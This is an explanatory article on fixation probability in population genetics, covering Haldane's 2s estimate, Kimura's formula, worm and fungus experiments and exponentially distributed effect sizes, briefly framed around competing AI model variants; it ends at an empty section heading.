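# Does a rare AI variant with a small fitness advantage usually take over? Fixation probability and exponential effect sizes

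## The question and its terms

Population genetics, a branch of biology, studies how heritable variants become common in a population or disappear from it. One of its oldest results is that a new variant with a small advantage usually disappears. Suppose that one member of a population of 100,000 carries a new variant, and that carriers leave on average 1.03 successors for every 1 that a rival leaves. The standard estimate for a single starting copy is a 6 per cent chance of taking over, twice the 3 per cent advantage. Otherwise the variant dies out, mostly within a few generations, because its single carrier may happen to leave no successors, and if it leaves one or two, the same may happen to them. In a calculation that ignores chance, the variant always takes over. The ratio of carriers to rivals grows by 3 per cent each generation, so carriers make up half the population after about 390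 generations and all but one member of it after about 780.

Some writers on AI apply this arithmetic to competing models. The variant might be a training recipe or a behavioural tendency, and the population is the set of models that developers copy, fine-tune and retrain. Whether the arithmetic applies depends a good deal on what the terms mean, and several have a narrower meaning in population genetics than in ordinary speech.

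### A population of ten

Suppose one individual in a population of ten carries a new variant. A variant is any heritable difference that only some members of a population carry. A generation is one round of replacement, in which the ten individuals produce ten successors that take their place. Among AI models, a round might be a release, a retraining run or a bout of copying, and the choice matters. The first carrier and its descendants form a lineage. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) define a genetic lineage as all the gene copies that descend from a new mutation. The AI counterpart is a model and the models that developers derive from it by copying, fine-tuning, retraining or merging.

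Fitness here means the expected number of successors that a carrier leaves in the next generation. A model with an excellent benchmark score that nobody copies or builds on has low fitness. The fitness advantage, s, is the proportional excess in expected successors, so a variant whose carriers leave an average of 1.03 successors when its competitors leave 1 has s = 0.03.

To get from one generation to the next, the usual rule is the Wright-Fisher model, which bears the names of Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, two founders of the field. Each generation is a random sample of the last. Each of the ten newcomers draws one parent from the present ten, regardless of what the other newcomers drew, and inherits that parent's type. A carrier weighs 1.03 in the draw and everyone else weighs 1. One parent may come up four times and another not at all, but the total stays at ten. A few lines of arithmetic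 then give the prospects for the next generation:

| Carriers now | Chance that one draw picks a carrier | Expected carriers next | Chance of no carriers next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 1.03 | 34% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 2.05 | 10% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 3.06 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 5.07 | 0.08% |

Suppose that two of the first ten draws pick the carrier, which happens about one time in five. The variant now has two carriers and looks safer. In the next round only one draw picks a carrier, and in the round after that none does. The variant has disappeared in three generations by chance alone.

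Drift is the change in a variant's frequency caused by such chance differences in reproduction. In the first generation, its effect is much larger than that of the fitness advantage. A lone carrier with no advantage would have a 35 per cent chance of leaving no carriers in the next generation, and a 3 per cent advantage lowers that chance to 34 per cent. The advantage raises the expected number of carriers by about 0.03, while the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure from the expected number) is nearly 1.

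If the draws had gone the other way, carriers might have filled all ten places. The variant would then have reached fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it. If inheritance is exact, fixation is permanent, because every later newcomer inherits from a carrier. Extinction is also permanent unless the same variant arises again.

Establishment comes earlier than fixation. A variant is established when it has escaped early chance loss and is common enough for its advantage, rather than chance, to determine what happens to it. A population of ten is too small to show this, because drift always outweighs a 3 per cent advantage among so few. Suppose instead that the population is 100,000 and each carrier's line has a 94 per cent chance of dying out, independently of the others. With fifty carriers, the chance that all their lines die out is only about 5 per cent. The variant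 is then fairly safe, although 99.95 per cent of the population still lacks it. Fisher wrote in 1922 that selection takes over from chance once the carriers are numerous, "though even then only a very small minority of the population may be affected" (quoted in Charlesworth 2022, *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*).

*Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) gives a modern proof that follows the same course. It treats a family of models that includes Wright-Fisher and divides the rise of a variant into three phases. Nearly all the risk of extinction falls in the first phase, when the variant has few carriers. In a large population, a variant that survives this phase almost certainly grows to a sizeable fraction of the population and then almost certainly takes over. Establishment and fixation therefore have nearly the same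 probability, unless a fitter variant appears in the meantime and displaces the established one.

### What goes into the model and what comes out

In the terms used by Smith and colleagues, the 3 per cent is an advantage in assigned fitness and the 6 per cent is a derived fitness. Assigned fitness is a quantity the modeller writes into the model at the start, usually some version of expected successors over a short period. Derived fitness is a longer-term outcome calculated from the model, such as the chance of fixation. Their leading example is a calculation J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. Haldane assigned 1 + s expected offspring to carriers and 1 to everyone else, and derived a fixation chance of 2s.

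The outcome depends on the assigned average and on the offspring variance, σ², which measures how much the number of successors varies between individuals. For a small advantage s, the chance that a single copy escapes loss is about 2s/σ². The Wright-Fisher model has a variance close to 1, so the 6 per cent figure needs no correction there. If a few individuals left very many successors and most left none, so that the variance were 3, the same advantage of 3 per cent would give a chance of only 2 per cent. Smith and colleagues loosely compare the formula to a signal-to-noise ratio.

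Derived measures can also rank types differently. Smith and colleagues simulated an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or wait in the soil, in a climate with occasional drought years when no seedlings reproduce. In an empty habitat, the long-run growth rate was highest when about 80 per cent of seeds germinated each year, but a newly arrived lineage was most likely to last twenty generations at a much lower germination rate. The question "Which type is fitter?" therefore has no single answer here. It is safest to use "fitness" only for the expected number of successors and "fixation probability" for the chance of fixation.

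Haldane's set-up also differs from the Wright-Fisher model in how it treats growth. Haldane gave carriers 1.03 expected offspring permanently, so a lineage that survives grows without limit. This is a fair approximation while carriers are few, but plainly wrong once they are many. In the Wright-Fisher model, the modeller sets the population size, and fitness affects only each member's expected share of the next generation. In the population of ten, a lone carrier expects 1.027 successors, slightly less than 1.03 because it competes for a limited number of places. When all ten are carriers, each expects exactly 1. A drawback of setting the size this way is that the population never shrinks, however unfit its members become.

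### Three questions behind one number

People who quote the 6 per cent may have any of three questions in mind, and these have very different answers. They may want to know whether this variant fixes, whether it is more likely to fix than a variant with no advantage, or whether some variant of its kind eventually fixes.

This figure applies only to a single variant, starting from one copy on one occasion. The fate of a kind of variant depends on how often it arises. At 6 per cent a try, twelve independent appearances give slightly better than even odds that at least one succeeds, and fifty give 95 per cent. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, report that before the 1960s researchers typically used fixation probabilities to work out how many times an advantageous mutant must enter a population before its success is fairly sure, or to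 note how seldom a harmful one becomes fixed. A success also counts if the variant does the same job by different means. Charlesworth points out that populations under the same pressure may adapt through different mutations, since chance decides which of the useful ones succeeds, and gives as an example the several genetic defences that humans have evolved against malaria.

The baseline for comparison is the fixation probability of a neutral variant, one with no advantage or disadvantage. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, one present member will eventually be the ancestor of everybody, and without selection each is equally likely to be that ancestor. A neutral variant that starts as a single copy therefore fixes with probability 1/N, or 1/(2N) in organisms with two copies of each gene. For N = 100,000, 1/N is 0.001 per cent, so an advantage of 3 per cent makes fixation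 roughly 6,000 times more likely but still improbable.

In a small population the contrast fades. The geneticist Motoo Kimura found an approximation that covers both cases, and Barrett, M’Gonigle and Otto (2006), in *The Distribution of Beneficial Mutant Effects Under Strong Selection*, give it as

P ≈ (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For s = 0.03, the fixation probability is 5.8 per cent when N = 100,000 and 13 per cent when N = 10, where a neutral variant would have a 10 per cent chance. The better variant is more likely to fix in the smaller population, but most of its chance there is luck that any new variant would share.

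Confusing these questions leads people to underestimate the long-run effect of selection or to overestimate a single copy's chance of taking over. Any one copy of the variant has a 94 per cent chance of failing, but a population that keeps producing the variant will very probably end up with it.

### Who worked it out

Fisher began the analysis of how mutations are lost by chance in his 1922 paper *On the Dominance Ratio*, partly in answer to two Dutch biologists, Arend and Anna Hagedoorn, who held that random fluctuation does more than selection to reduce the variability of a species. He used a branching process, in which each carrier leaves a random number of successors independently of the others. As Charlesworth recounts, this implies that a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage has a one in three chance of vanishing in the first generation. Fisher estimated that a neutral mutation has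 a 2 per cent chance of lasting a hundred generations, and that those that last have about fifty copies on average. The paper also used the sampling scheme now called the Wright-Fisher model, though the term "drift" came later, from Wright.

Haldane extended the calculation from the first generations to the ultimate outcome and obtained the fixation probability of 2s. The French mathematician I. J. Bienaymé had already found the underlying equation in 1845, while studying the survival of family names. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, restates that Haldane's result holds when s is small and the number of offspring roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern of counts that arises when many independent chances each have a low probability.

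Fisher and Haldane took the size of the advantage as given in their calculations. John Gillespie proposed that advantages follow an exponential distribution, with many small ones and few large. McCandlish and Stoltzfus describe how, in papers from 1983 and 1984, he combined Haldane's 2s with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In *The Causes of Molecular Evolution*, Gillespie (1991) applied a related argument to the fitness gap between the best and second-best versions of a gene. H. Allen Orr later extended the theory, and Barrett and colleagues credit both men with the work on how beneficial effects vary in size.

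The estimate reached writers on AI largely through a blog post. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, used a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage and a 6 per cent chance of taking over to show how inefficient natural selection is compared with a human programmer, and posts on AI from 2025 and 2026 link back to it. He specified that the 6 per cent is the chance "at least on that occasion", meaning for a single occurrence of the mutation. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million bases, the mutation recurs about once every hundred generations. At that rate, it takes roughly 1,200 generations to reach an even chance of taking over.

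Two details of the post need correcting. Its footnote cites Part IV of Haldane's series of papers, but the calculation is in Part V. Its formula for how long a successful variant takes to spread, 2 ln(N)/s, gives 768 generations in a population of 100,000. Smith and colleagues' formula for a Wright-Fisher population, 2(ln(sN) + 0.577)/s, applies only to variants that reach fixation and gives about 570. These variants spread faster than average growth would suggest, because a lineage that survives its first generations tends to have grown unusually fast in them.

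## Why a single copy with a small advantage is usually lost

The 6 per cent chance that a variant with a 3 per cent advantage takes over comes from an equation that describes one carrier over one generation. It assumes a population so large that carriers rarely compete with each other.

Let P be the chance that the carrier's lineage lasts indefinitely, so the chance that it dies out is 1 − P. If the carrier leaves k successors, its lineage dies out only if all of their lines die out. Each successor has the same advantage as the first carrier, so its line also dies out with chance 1 − P. The lines do not affect one another, so the chance that all k die out is (1 − P)^k, which correctly equals 1 when k is 0.

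The number of successors a carrier leaves, k, varies by chance. Fisher assumed that k follows a Poisson distribution, as Charlesworth explains. kr-colab's course notes, *Probabilities of fixation*, show that this assumption suits the Wright-Fisher model. In that model, a carrier has a chance of about (1 + s)/N of filling each of N places, so k is close to a Poisson count with mean 1 + s. For s = 0.03, the carrier has a 35.7 per cent chance of leaving no successor, 36.8 per cent of leaving one, 18.9 per cent of leaving two, and 8.6 per cent of leaving three or more.

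The Poisson probability of k successors is e^(−m) m^k / k!, where m = 1 + s. Multiplying it by (1 − P)^k and adding up over all k gives e^(−m) × e^(m(1 − P)), which simplifies to

1 − P = exp(−(1 + s)P).

P = 0 always solves this equation. If s is positive, there is also a solution above zero, which is the lineage's actual chance of surviving. This follows from calculating Q, the chance that the lineage has died out by a given generation. Q starts at 0, and each new value is exp(−(1 + s)(1 − Q)), where Q is the previous generation's value. For s = 0.03, Q is 35.7, 51.6, 60.7, 66.7 and 71.0 per cent over the first five generations and 81.6 per cent by the tenth. It levels off at 94.2 per cent, which leaves P = 5.8 per cent. Three quarters of the lineages that ever die out have done so by the fifth generation. If s is zero or negative, the equation has no positive solution, and every lineage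 eventually dies out.

### From the equation to 2s

Nobody can solve the equation for P in elementary terms, but a series gets close. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −ln(1 − P) = (1 + s)P. The left side expands to P + P²/2 + P³/3 and so on. Subtracting P from both sides and dividing by P leaves

P/2 + P²/3 + … = s.

When s is small, P²/3 is much smaller than P/2, so P is about 2s. Substituting 2s for P in the P² term gives a more accurate estimate, P ≈ 2s − (8/3)s². Bürger gives the next term as +(28/9)s³.

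| Advantage s | 2s | 2s − (8/3)s² | Exact P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.97% | 1.97% |
| 0.03 | 6.0% | 5.76% | 5.77% |
| 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.10 | 20.0% | 17.3% | 17.6% |
| 0.20 | 40.0% | 29.3% | 31.4% |
| 0.50 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 58.3% |

Haldane's approximation of 2s is accurate enough for an advantage s of up to about 5 per cent, but it is useless by 50 per cent, where it gives a fixation probability of 1. The simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* show the same pattern. Each run began with one carrier in a population of 250,000 and continued until the variant had either vanished or spread to everyone. Across 200,000 runs for each value of s, the share in which the variant spread to everyone was close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew.

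Solving the equation for s gives the advantage needed for a given chance of survival P: s = −ln(1 − P)/P − 1. For P = 1/2, s is 2 ln 2 − 1, or 0.386, so a single copy needs an advantage of nearly 39 per cent to have an even chance of survival. A 90 per cent chance requires an advantage of 156 per cent. Charlesworth remarks that students are often surprised that a variant with a 10 per cent advantage still has about an 80 per cent chance of being lost. These figures assume that s is known. If it is not, the chance of survival is an average over the possible values of s.

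### When some individuals leave far more successors than others

A second argument shows where the 2 comes from and does without the Poisson distribution. A carrier expects (1 + s)P successors whose lines last. The chance that at least one such line lasts is P. The expected number exceeds the chance by sP, and the excess can only come from carriers with two or more lasting lines. Now count pairs. A carrier with k successors has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of them, and when the mean is close to 1 the average number of pairs is close to σ²/2, where σ² is the offspring variance. Both lines of a pair last with probability P². Cases of three or more lasting lines are rare enough to ignore, so sP ≈ σ²P²/2, and

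P ≈ 2s/σ².

A new variant is more likely to be lost when the number of successors varies widely between carriers, because the lasting lines are then concentrated in a few families and more carriers leave no successors. For a 10 per cent advantage in a population of 1,000, Bürger calculates that the chance of fixation is 33 per cent if the variance in the number of successors is half the mean, 18 per cent if the two are equal, and 3.9 per cent if the variance is five times the mean. The same paper gives a more extreme example, in which carriers have a 20 per cent advantage and a variance about a hundred times that of the Poisson case. Their chance of survival is 0.47 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the Poisson case.

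The Moran model, which bears the name of the statistician P. A. P. Moran, shows that this matters even in a standard textbook setting. Here the population does not turn over all at once. At each step one member reproduces and one dies; carriers reproduce at 1 + s times the rate of the others and die at the same rate. While carriers are rare, the next event in a lone carrier's life is a birth with probability (1 + s)/(2 + s) and its death with probability 1/(2 + s). A birth leaves two lines, which must both die out. The chance of extinction, Q, therefore satisfies

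Q = 1/(2 + s) + Q²(1 + s)/(2 + s),

and the solution below 1 is Q = 1/(1 + s). A single copy survives with probability s/(1 + s), which is about s, or 2.9 per cent for a 3 per cent advantage. That is half the Wright-Fisher figure, because the number of births before a death has a variance of about 2.

Both arguments follow a lineage that can grow without limit, not a population of fixed size. Boenkost and colleagues largely extended the result to fixed-size populations. They proved that the ratio of the true fixation probability to 2s/σ² tends to 1 as N grows, provided that s shrinks in proportion to N^(−b) with b between 0 and 1/2. Roughly, the advantage must stay well above 1/√N. For N = 100,000 that threshold is 0.0032, so a 3 per cent advantage is well above it, though a limit theorem gives no exact cutoff for any particular population size. Their companion paper covers advantages between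 1/N and 1/√N by tracing ancestry backwards. For b exactly 1/2, they only conjecture that the formula holds. The proof also requires that no individual's pool of descendants be too large relative to everyone else's. They sketch a weaker version of this condition, but some such condition is necessary because the formula is meaningless if the offspring variance is infinite.

### How soon the danger of loss passes

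A lineage that has lasted for a while is a better bet than a new one, and Bürger's paper gives a bound on how long "a while" is. For Poisson offspring the bound is

T ≤ ln((1 + 1/ε)(1 − P)) / −ln((1 + s)(1 − P)).

The chance that a lineage survives T generations is at most (1 + ε) times P, its chance of never dying out. A lineage still alive after T generations therefore has a chance of at least 1/(1 + ε) of never dying out. This is at least 50 per cent when ε = 1 and at least 99 per cent when ε = 0.01.

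| Advantage s | Generations until prospects are even | Until 91% | Until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67 | 238 | 460 |
| 0.03 | 21 | 78 | 153 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 22 | 45 |

A lineage with a weak advantage has a low chance of survival and also stays at risk for a long time, since the period of risk is roughly proportional to 1/s. At s = 0.03, lineages that have lasted 21 generations contain about 16 carriers on average, far too few to notice in the overall frequencies of a population of 100,000.

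### Populations of limited size

gcbias' *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* explains that 2s is, strictly speaking, the chance that a variant never disappears from an infinite population. In a finite population of N, the variant only has to reach N copies, when no rivals remain.

Kimura's formula takes this into account. Let u(x) be the chance of fixation when a fraction x of the population carries the variant. In one generation of the Wright-Fisher model, x changes by s·x(1 − x) on average, with variance x(1 − x)/N. The chance of eventual fixation cannot change on average from one generation to the next, since any expected change would already be part of it. For small steps this gives u″ = −2Ns·u′. The solution has to be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so it is

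u(x) = (1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For a single copy x = 1/N, and this becomes the familiar (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

If s is close to zero, the numerator is about 2s and the denominator about 2Ns, so the ratio is about 1/N, the neutral chance. If Ns is large, the denominator is close to 1, so the chance barely depends on N. With s = 0.03, the chance is 7.0 per cent in a population of 30 and 5.8 per cent in one of 100, and increasing the population further makes almost no difference.

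Harmful variants can also take over, although the branching process gives them zero probability of doing so. A variant with a 3 per cent disadvantage fixes 7.5 per cent of the time in a population of 10, not far below the neutral 10 per cent, but only 0.015 per cent of the time in a population of 100. In small populations, therefore, a variant's takeover is weak evidence that it was better.

Kimura's formula is an approximation because it treats x as continuous. Bürger compares it with exact values for the Wright-Fisher model. For s = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the exact chance is 17.6 per cent, the branching process gives 17.6 and Kimura's formula gives 18.1. Bürger and Warren Ewens proved that the formula always overestimates the chance. For offspring variances other than 1, dividing both exponents by σ² is usually accurate enough.

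### Starting with more than one copy

If n carriers start out together and their lines are independent, all of them die out with probability (1 − P)^n. At least one lasts with probability

1 − (1 − P)^n.

A variant with fitness advantage s needs about 0.35/s copies to have an even chance of taking over. That is twelve copies at s = 0.03, 35 at s = 0.01 and four at s = 0.1.

Whether carriers die independently matters more than it may seem. If a single accident would kill all twelve carriers, having twelve protects the variant from that accident no better than having one.

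### How long a successful variant takes

The rough formula 2 ln(N)/s comes out too high because surviving lineages grow faster than the average lineage. In the branching process with s = 0.03, the average lineage has 1.03^t carriers after t generations, but this average includes lineages that have died out. Once only a fraction P of lineages is left, the survivors must average 1.03^t/P carriers each, as many as if each had started with 1/P copies, about 17, instead of one.

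Similarly, near the end of the takeover, the last few rivals die out by chance sooner than a steady decline would remove them. With both effects included, the estimate is 2(ln(2sN) + 0.577)/s, where 0.577 is Euler's constant and corrects for the spread of lineages around their average. For N = 100,000, this gives about 620 generations. Smith and colleagues use sN instead of 2sN in the logarithm, which shortens the estimate by 46 generations. Their version fits an offspring variance of 2, as in the Moran model, better than the Wright-Fisher model they apply it to, but the difference is small compared with the total.

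Population size matters little. A population ten times larger adds only about 150 generations, because the variant spreads exponentially for most of the way.

### A test with worms

Biologists used these results for decades before anyone tested them directly in living populations. Chelo, Nédli and colleagues (2013) reported such a test in *An experimental test on the probability of extinction of new genetic variants*. They used the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long that mostly fertilises itself and so passes on its genes nearly unchanged. They derived two inbred lines from one laboratory population and gave one of them, the invader, a gene for green fluorescent protein. Then they placed two or five green worms among 1,000 of the other line and counted the green ones under a microscope over the following generations.

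The procedure produces a worm population that closely approximates the Wright-Fisher model. Chelo describes the four-day cycle in *Experimental determination of invasive fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans*. The experimenter washes the worms off the plate, kills the adults with a bleach solution that spares the eggs, lets the eggs hatch, and moves 1,000 larvae to a fresh plate. Each generation therefore starts at the same time, with the same number of worms and no surviving parents.

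Of 35 populations that began with two invaders, 37 per cent had lost them after five generations, although the invading line had a high advantage. Populations lost their invaders less often when they began with five, and more often when the invaders were the less fit line. These results agree with the theory, but they test the direction of its predictions more than the value 2s. In a Poisson branching process, two carriers with a 17 per cent advantage would die out within five generations 37 per cent of the time, and two neutral carriers 54 per cent of the time. With only 35 populations, the observed share is consistent with almost any advantage between zero and 40 per cent.

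Chelo also writes that extinctions should be negligible above ln(2)/s individuals, but that threshold is too low. For s = 0.03 it is 23 carriers, and the formula for independent copies still gives them a 25 per cent chance of dying out.

The biologist Jeremy Yoder raised a different doubt in The Molecular Ecologist's *The "sieve" of selection—and of scientific discovery* (2014). He asked how the worms could behave very differently from Haldane's model if the experimenters impose separate generations and control almost everything else, and whether the experiment is any better than a computer simulation. The objection has some force for the early generations, but less for the later ones, because the worms did then depart from the model.

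When the team started with more invaders, to imitate a variant that had already established itself, the advantage depended on how common the invaders were. The institute's press release, *Fate of new genes cannot be predicted* (Medical Xpress, 2013), reports that the invading type did better than its rival below 5 per cent of the population and worse above that level. Selection would then hold it near 5 per cent instead of carrying it to fixation. So a variant can survive the early risk of being lost by chance and still never take over, even in a laboratory population designed to satisfy the model's assumptions.

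A fungus experiment appeared the year before the study, although the press release presents the study as the first direct test of Haldane's theory. In *Model and test in a fungus*, Gifford, de Visser and Wahl (2012) introduced 11 adapted strains into wild-type populations of different densities. Fitter strains survived more often, survival was less likely in denser wild-type populations, and a model based on colony growth accurately predicted the survival rate of most strains. As Chelo notes, the experiment is limited because the team could not know exactly how many invaders each population had received.

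### The six premises

The estimate that a single copy takes over with probability 2s needs all of the following, besides an offspring variance close to 1.

1. The variant starts as one copy. With n independent copies, 1 − (1 − P)^n replaces P.
2. Carriers reproduce independently. Otherwise the chance that k lines all die out is not (1 − P)^k.
3. The advantage is constant. The equation gives every later carrier the same s as the first, whatever the year and however common the variant has become.
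4. Inheritance is exact, so that each successor of a carrier is itself a carrier with the full advantage.
5. No better rival arises in the hundreds of generations between establishment and fixation.
6. The population is large, with Ns well above 1. In a smaller one, Kimura's formula replaces 2s.

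## What changes when effect sizes are exponentially distributed

The calculation so far gives every new variant the same known advantage. In reality, advantages differ between variants, and nobody knows the advantage of one that has just appeared. If advantages follow an exponential distribution, as Gillespie proposed, the average chance of survival hardly changes, but the variants that survive are a very unrepresentative sample of those that arose.

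Each variant still keeps the same advantage s permanently, but s is now drawn from an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is the mean effect m. The density of new variants at advantage s is (1/m)e^(−s/m), which is highest at zero and falls steadily as s increases. A share e^(−x/m) of new variants have an advantage above x. For m = 0.03, 37 per cent have an advantage above 3 per cent, 3.6 per cent have one above 10 per cent, and about one in 800 has one above 20 per cent.

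### The average chance of survival

Averaging over s requires a formula for the chance of survival that works at every s, including the large values where Haldane's 2s fails. Barrett and colleagues use the form that Kimura's formula takes in a large population, P(s) = 1 − e^(−2s), which is always below 1. It slightly overestimates the chance of survival, giving 86 per cent at s = 1, where the exact value is 80 per cent.

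To get the average, multiply P(s) by the density and integrate over all s. The density alone integrates to 1. The part with e^(−2s) is (1/m) times the integral of e^(−s(1/m + 2)), which comes to 1/(1 + 2m). The average chance of survival is therefore

P̄ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2m) = 2m/(1 + 2m).

At m = 0.03 this is 5.66 per cent. If every variant had an advantage of exactly 3 per cent, the same approximation would give 5.82 per cent. Haldane's exact equation gives slightly lower figures, 5.56 and 5.77 per cent, with a similar gap between them.

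The average barely changes because P is nearly proportional to s when s is small. If P were exactly 2s, its average would be exactly 2m, whatever the distribution of s. The average falls slightly because P rises less steeply as s grows. Raising an advantage from 3 to 6 per cent adds 5.5 percentage points to the chance of survival, while removing the 3 per cent advantage subtracts 5.8, so spreading the effects out lowers the average. Since P ≈ 2s − 2s², the drop depends on the average of s², which is m² if all variants are alike and 2m² if their effects are exponentially distributed. The average chance therefore falls by about 2m², which is 0.18 percentage points at m = 0.03, compared with an exact drop of 0.16.

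Barrett and colleagues extend the formula to populations that repeatedly shrink and regrow, such as laboratory cultures that an experimenter keeps diluting. Variants die out more easily in these populations, so 2s is multiplied by a ratio r below 1. This ratio is the effective population size (the size of a steady population with the same amount of drift) divided by the actual average size. The average chance is then 2mr/(1 + 2mr). For a culture that doubles seven times between dilutions, r is about 0.27, which lowers the chance at m = 0.03 to 1.6 per cent. This version is a conjecture, because nobody has derived it for strong selection, but it was accurate to within a factor of two in their simulations. Even with that error, the pattern of growth and dilution clearly affects the average far more than the spread of effects does.

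### Which variants survive

When m = 0.03, new variants have an average survival chance of 5.66 per cent, but about 62 per cent of them have a lower chance. The median variant has an advantage of 0.69m, or 2.1 per cent, and a 4.1 per cent chance of survival. A minority of variants with large effects raises the average, and that minority supplies most of the survivors.

The density of effects among survivors is the density among new variants multiplied by P(s), then divided by P̄ so that it adds up to 1. When m is small, P(s) is close to 2s and the result is

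g(s) ≈ (s/m²)e^(−s/m).

This curve starts at zero, rises to a peak at s = m and then tails off. Its mean is 2m, twice the mean among new variants.

| Advantage | Share of new variants | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Below m/10 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Above m | 37% | 74% |
| Above 2m | 14% | 41% |
| Above 3m | 5% | 20% |

These shares are limits for small m; at m = 0.03 the true shares of survivors are within two percentage points of them.

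Without the approximation, the survivors' effects have the same distribution as the sum of two independent exponential draws, one with mean m and the other with mean m/(1 + 2m). For small m the two means are nearly equal, so the survivors' average effect is about 2m. At m = 0.03 it is 5.8 per cent.

*Dynamics of fixation of advantageous mutations* (de Oliveira and Campos, 2018) also finds the doubling. It averages Haldane's equation over exponential effects and compares the results with simulations of 1,000 individuals. The population also accumulated harmful mutations, each of which cut fitness by a tenth. A steady supply of these lowered every beneficial variant's chance of fixing. For most values of m, it also raised the survivors' average effect, because only variants with a large effect could overcome a poor genetic background. At very small m and a high rate of harmful mutation, however,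 the survivors in the simulations averaged only about m, not the 2m that the theory gave, because drift then determines which variants fix and the survivors are close to a random sample. The doubling holds only where typical advantages are large enough for selection to outweigh drift.

Takeovers raise fitness more, on average, when effects are exponentially distributed than when all variants have the same advantage. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) presents a model in which the number of takeovers per generation depends on the population size, the rate at which beneficial mutations arise and their mean advantage m, but not on the spread of their effects, provided that the variants do not interfere with one another. A variant with advantage s takes over with probability about 2s and then raises fitness by roughly s, so its expected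 gain is about 2s². This averages 2m² for identical variants and 4m² for exponential ones. At m = 0.03 the exact ratio is 1.89, so the population with exponential effects has slightly fewer takeovers but nearly twice the fitness gain.

The larger effects also shorten the typical takeover. In a population of 100,000, the median survivor has an advantage of 4.9 per cent and takes about 400 generations to fix, compared with 620 for a variant with a 3 per cent advantage. The average time over all survivors is still close to 600 generations, because the few survivors with small effects are extremely slow to fix.

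The weighting toward large effects has limits, which were at issue in a dispute about the origin of language. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky had argued that the ability to combine words into nested structures came from a single mutation with an enormous advantage. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/30 by the chance of fixation and asked how a population of 1,500 would reach a total advantage of 1. Large mutations are much more likely to fix once they occur, but they are so rare that, under these assumptions, only about one in a trillion of the mutations that fix would have an advantage of 1 or more. In nearly all the simulated histories, at least one step had an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4, and the total number of steps was modest. The figure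 of 1/30 comes from a small set of virus mutations, rounded up to avoid bias against large effects, and its relevance to human ancestors is unknown. The conclusion does not depend on its exact value, because an exponential tail shrinks much faster than the chance of fixation grows.

### More or less variation than the exponential

An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, which is a strong restriction. Barrett and colleagues relax it with the gamma distribution, which has a second parameter, the coefficient of variation cv (the standard deviation divided by the mean). At cv = 1 the gamma distribution is exponential. At lower values it has a hump around the mean. At higher values it is L-shaped, with a mass of tiny effects and a long tail of large ones. The average chance of survival becomes

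P̄ = 1 − (1 + 2cv²m)^(−1/cv²).

| Mean effect m | All alike | cv = 0.5 | cv = 1 (exponential) | cv = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98% | 1.98% | 1.96% | 1.91% |
| 0.03 | 5.82% | 5.78% | 5.66% | 5.24% |
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 13.7% |
| 0.3 | 45.1% | 42.8% | 37.5% | 26.4% |
| 1 | 86.5% | 80.2% | 66.7% | 42.3% |

For a mean effect of 3 per cent, the average chance of fixation stays between 5.2 and 5.8 per cent across very different distributions of effect sizes. Someone who needs only that average can largely ignore the shape of the distribution and concentrate on estimating the mean effect.

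The shape of the distribution matters much more for the individual variant. With cv = 2 and m = 0.03, the median new variant has an advantage of about 0.5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of survival. The variants that survive have an average advantage of 13.5 per cent, four and a half times the mean among new variants. For small m, the survivors' mean advantage is m(1 + cv²), so it rises quickly with the spread.

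### When the advantages are large

To test their formulas, Barrett and colleagues simulated Wright-Fisher populations without sexual recombination. New beneficial mutations arose at random each generation, each with its own s drawn from a gamma distribution. A run ended when every individual carried the same mutation. They did 200 runs for each of the 135 combinations of five mean effects (0.01, 0.1, 1, 2 and 10), three values of cv (0.5, 1 and 2), three population sizes (100,000, 1 million and 10 million) and three rates of beneficial mutation (one per 100,000, 10 million or 1 billion individuals per generation).

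The typical effect of the variants that fixed closely matched the theory throughout this range. An older formula that takes the chance of survival as 2s consistently overestimated this effect, because it gives variants with very large effects a chance above 1. Where beneficial mutations were common, competition between them further increased the effects of those that fixed.

When selection is strong, the survivors' effect sizes are closer to those of new variants. Once an advantage is large enough to make survival likely, increasing it further raises P(s) only slightly. The survivors' mean is 1.94 times m at m = 0.03, 1.33 times at m = 1 and 1.05 times at m = 10. The ratio falls because the second of the two exponential draws has mean m/(1 + 2m), which stays below 0.5 however large m becomes.

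This affects anyone who uses successful variants to estimate the average advantage of all new variants. Suppose the successful variants have an average advantage of 1.33. Halving that figure, as the rule for small effects suggests, gives an average of 0.67 for new variants, but the true average is 1.

Experiments with two species of bacteria, one already well adapted to its food and one that at first grew very poorly, both found a humped distribution of effects among successful mutations. The experimenters attributed the hump to a combination of early loss and competition between mutations. Barrett and colleagues show that early loss alone is enough to turn an exponential distribution into a humped one, so a hump among successful mutations is not evidence against an exponential distribution among new ones. They also show that beneficial mutations in these experiments were probably too rare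 to compete much.

### Which variant takes over next

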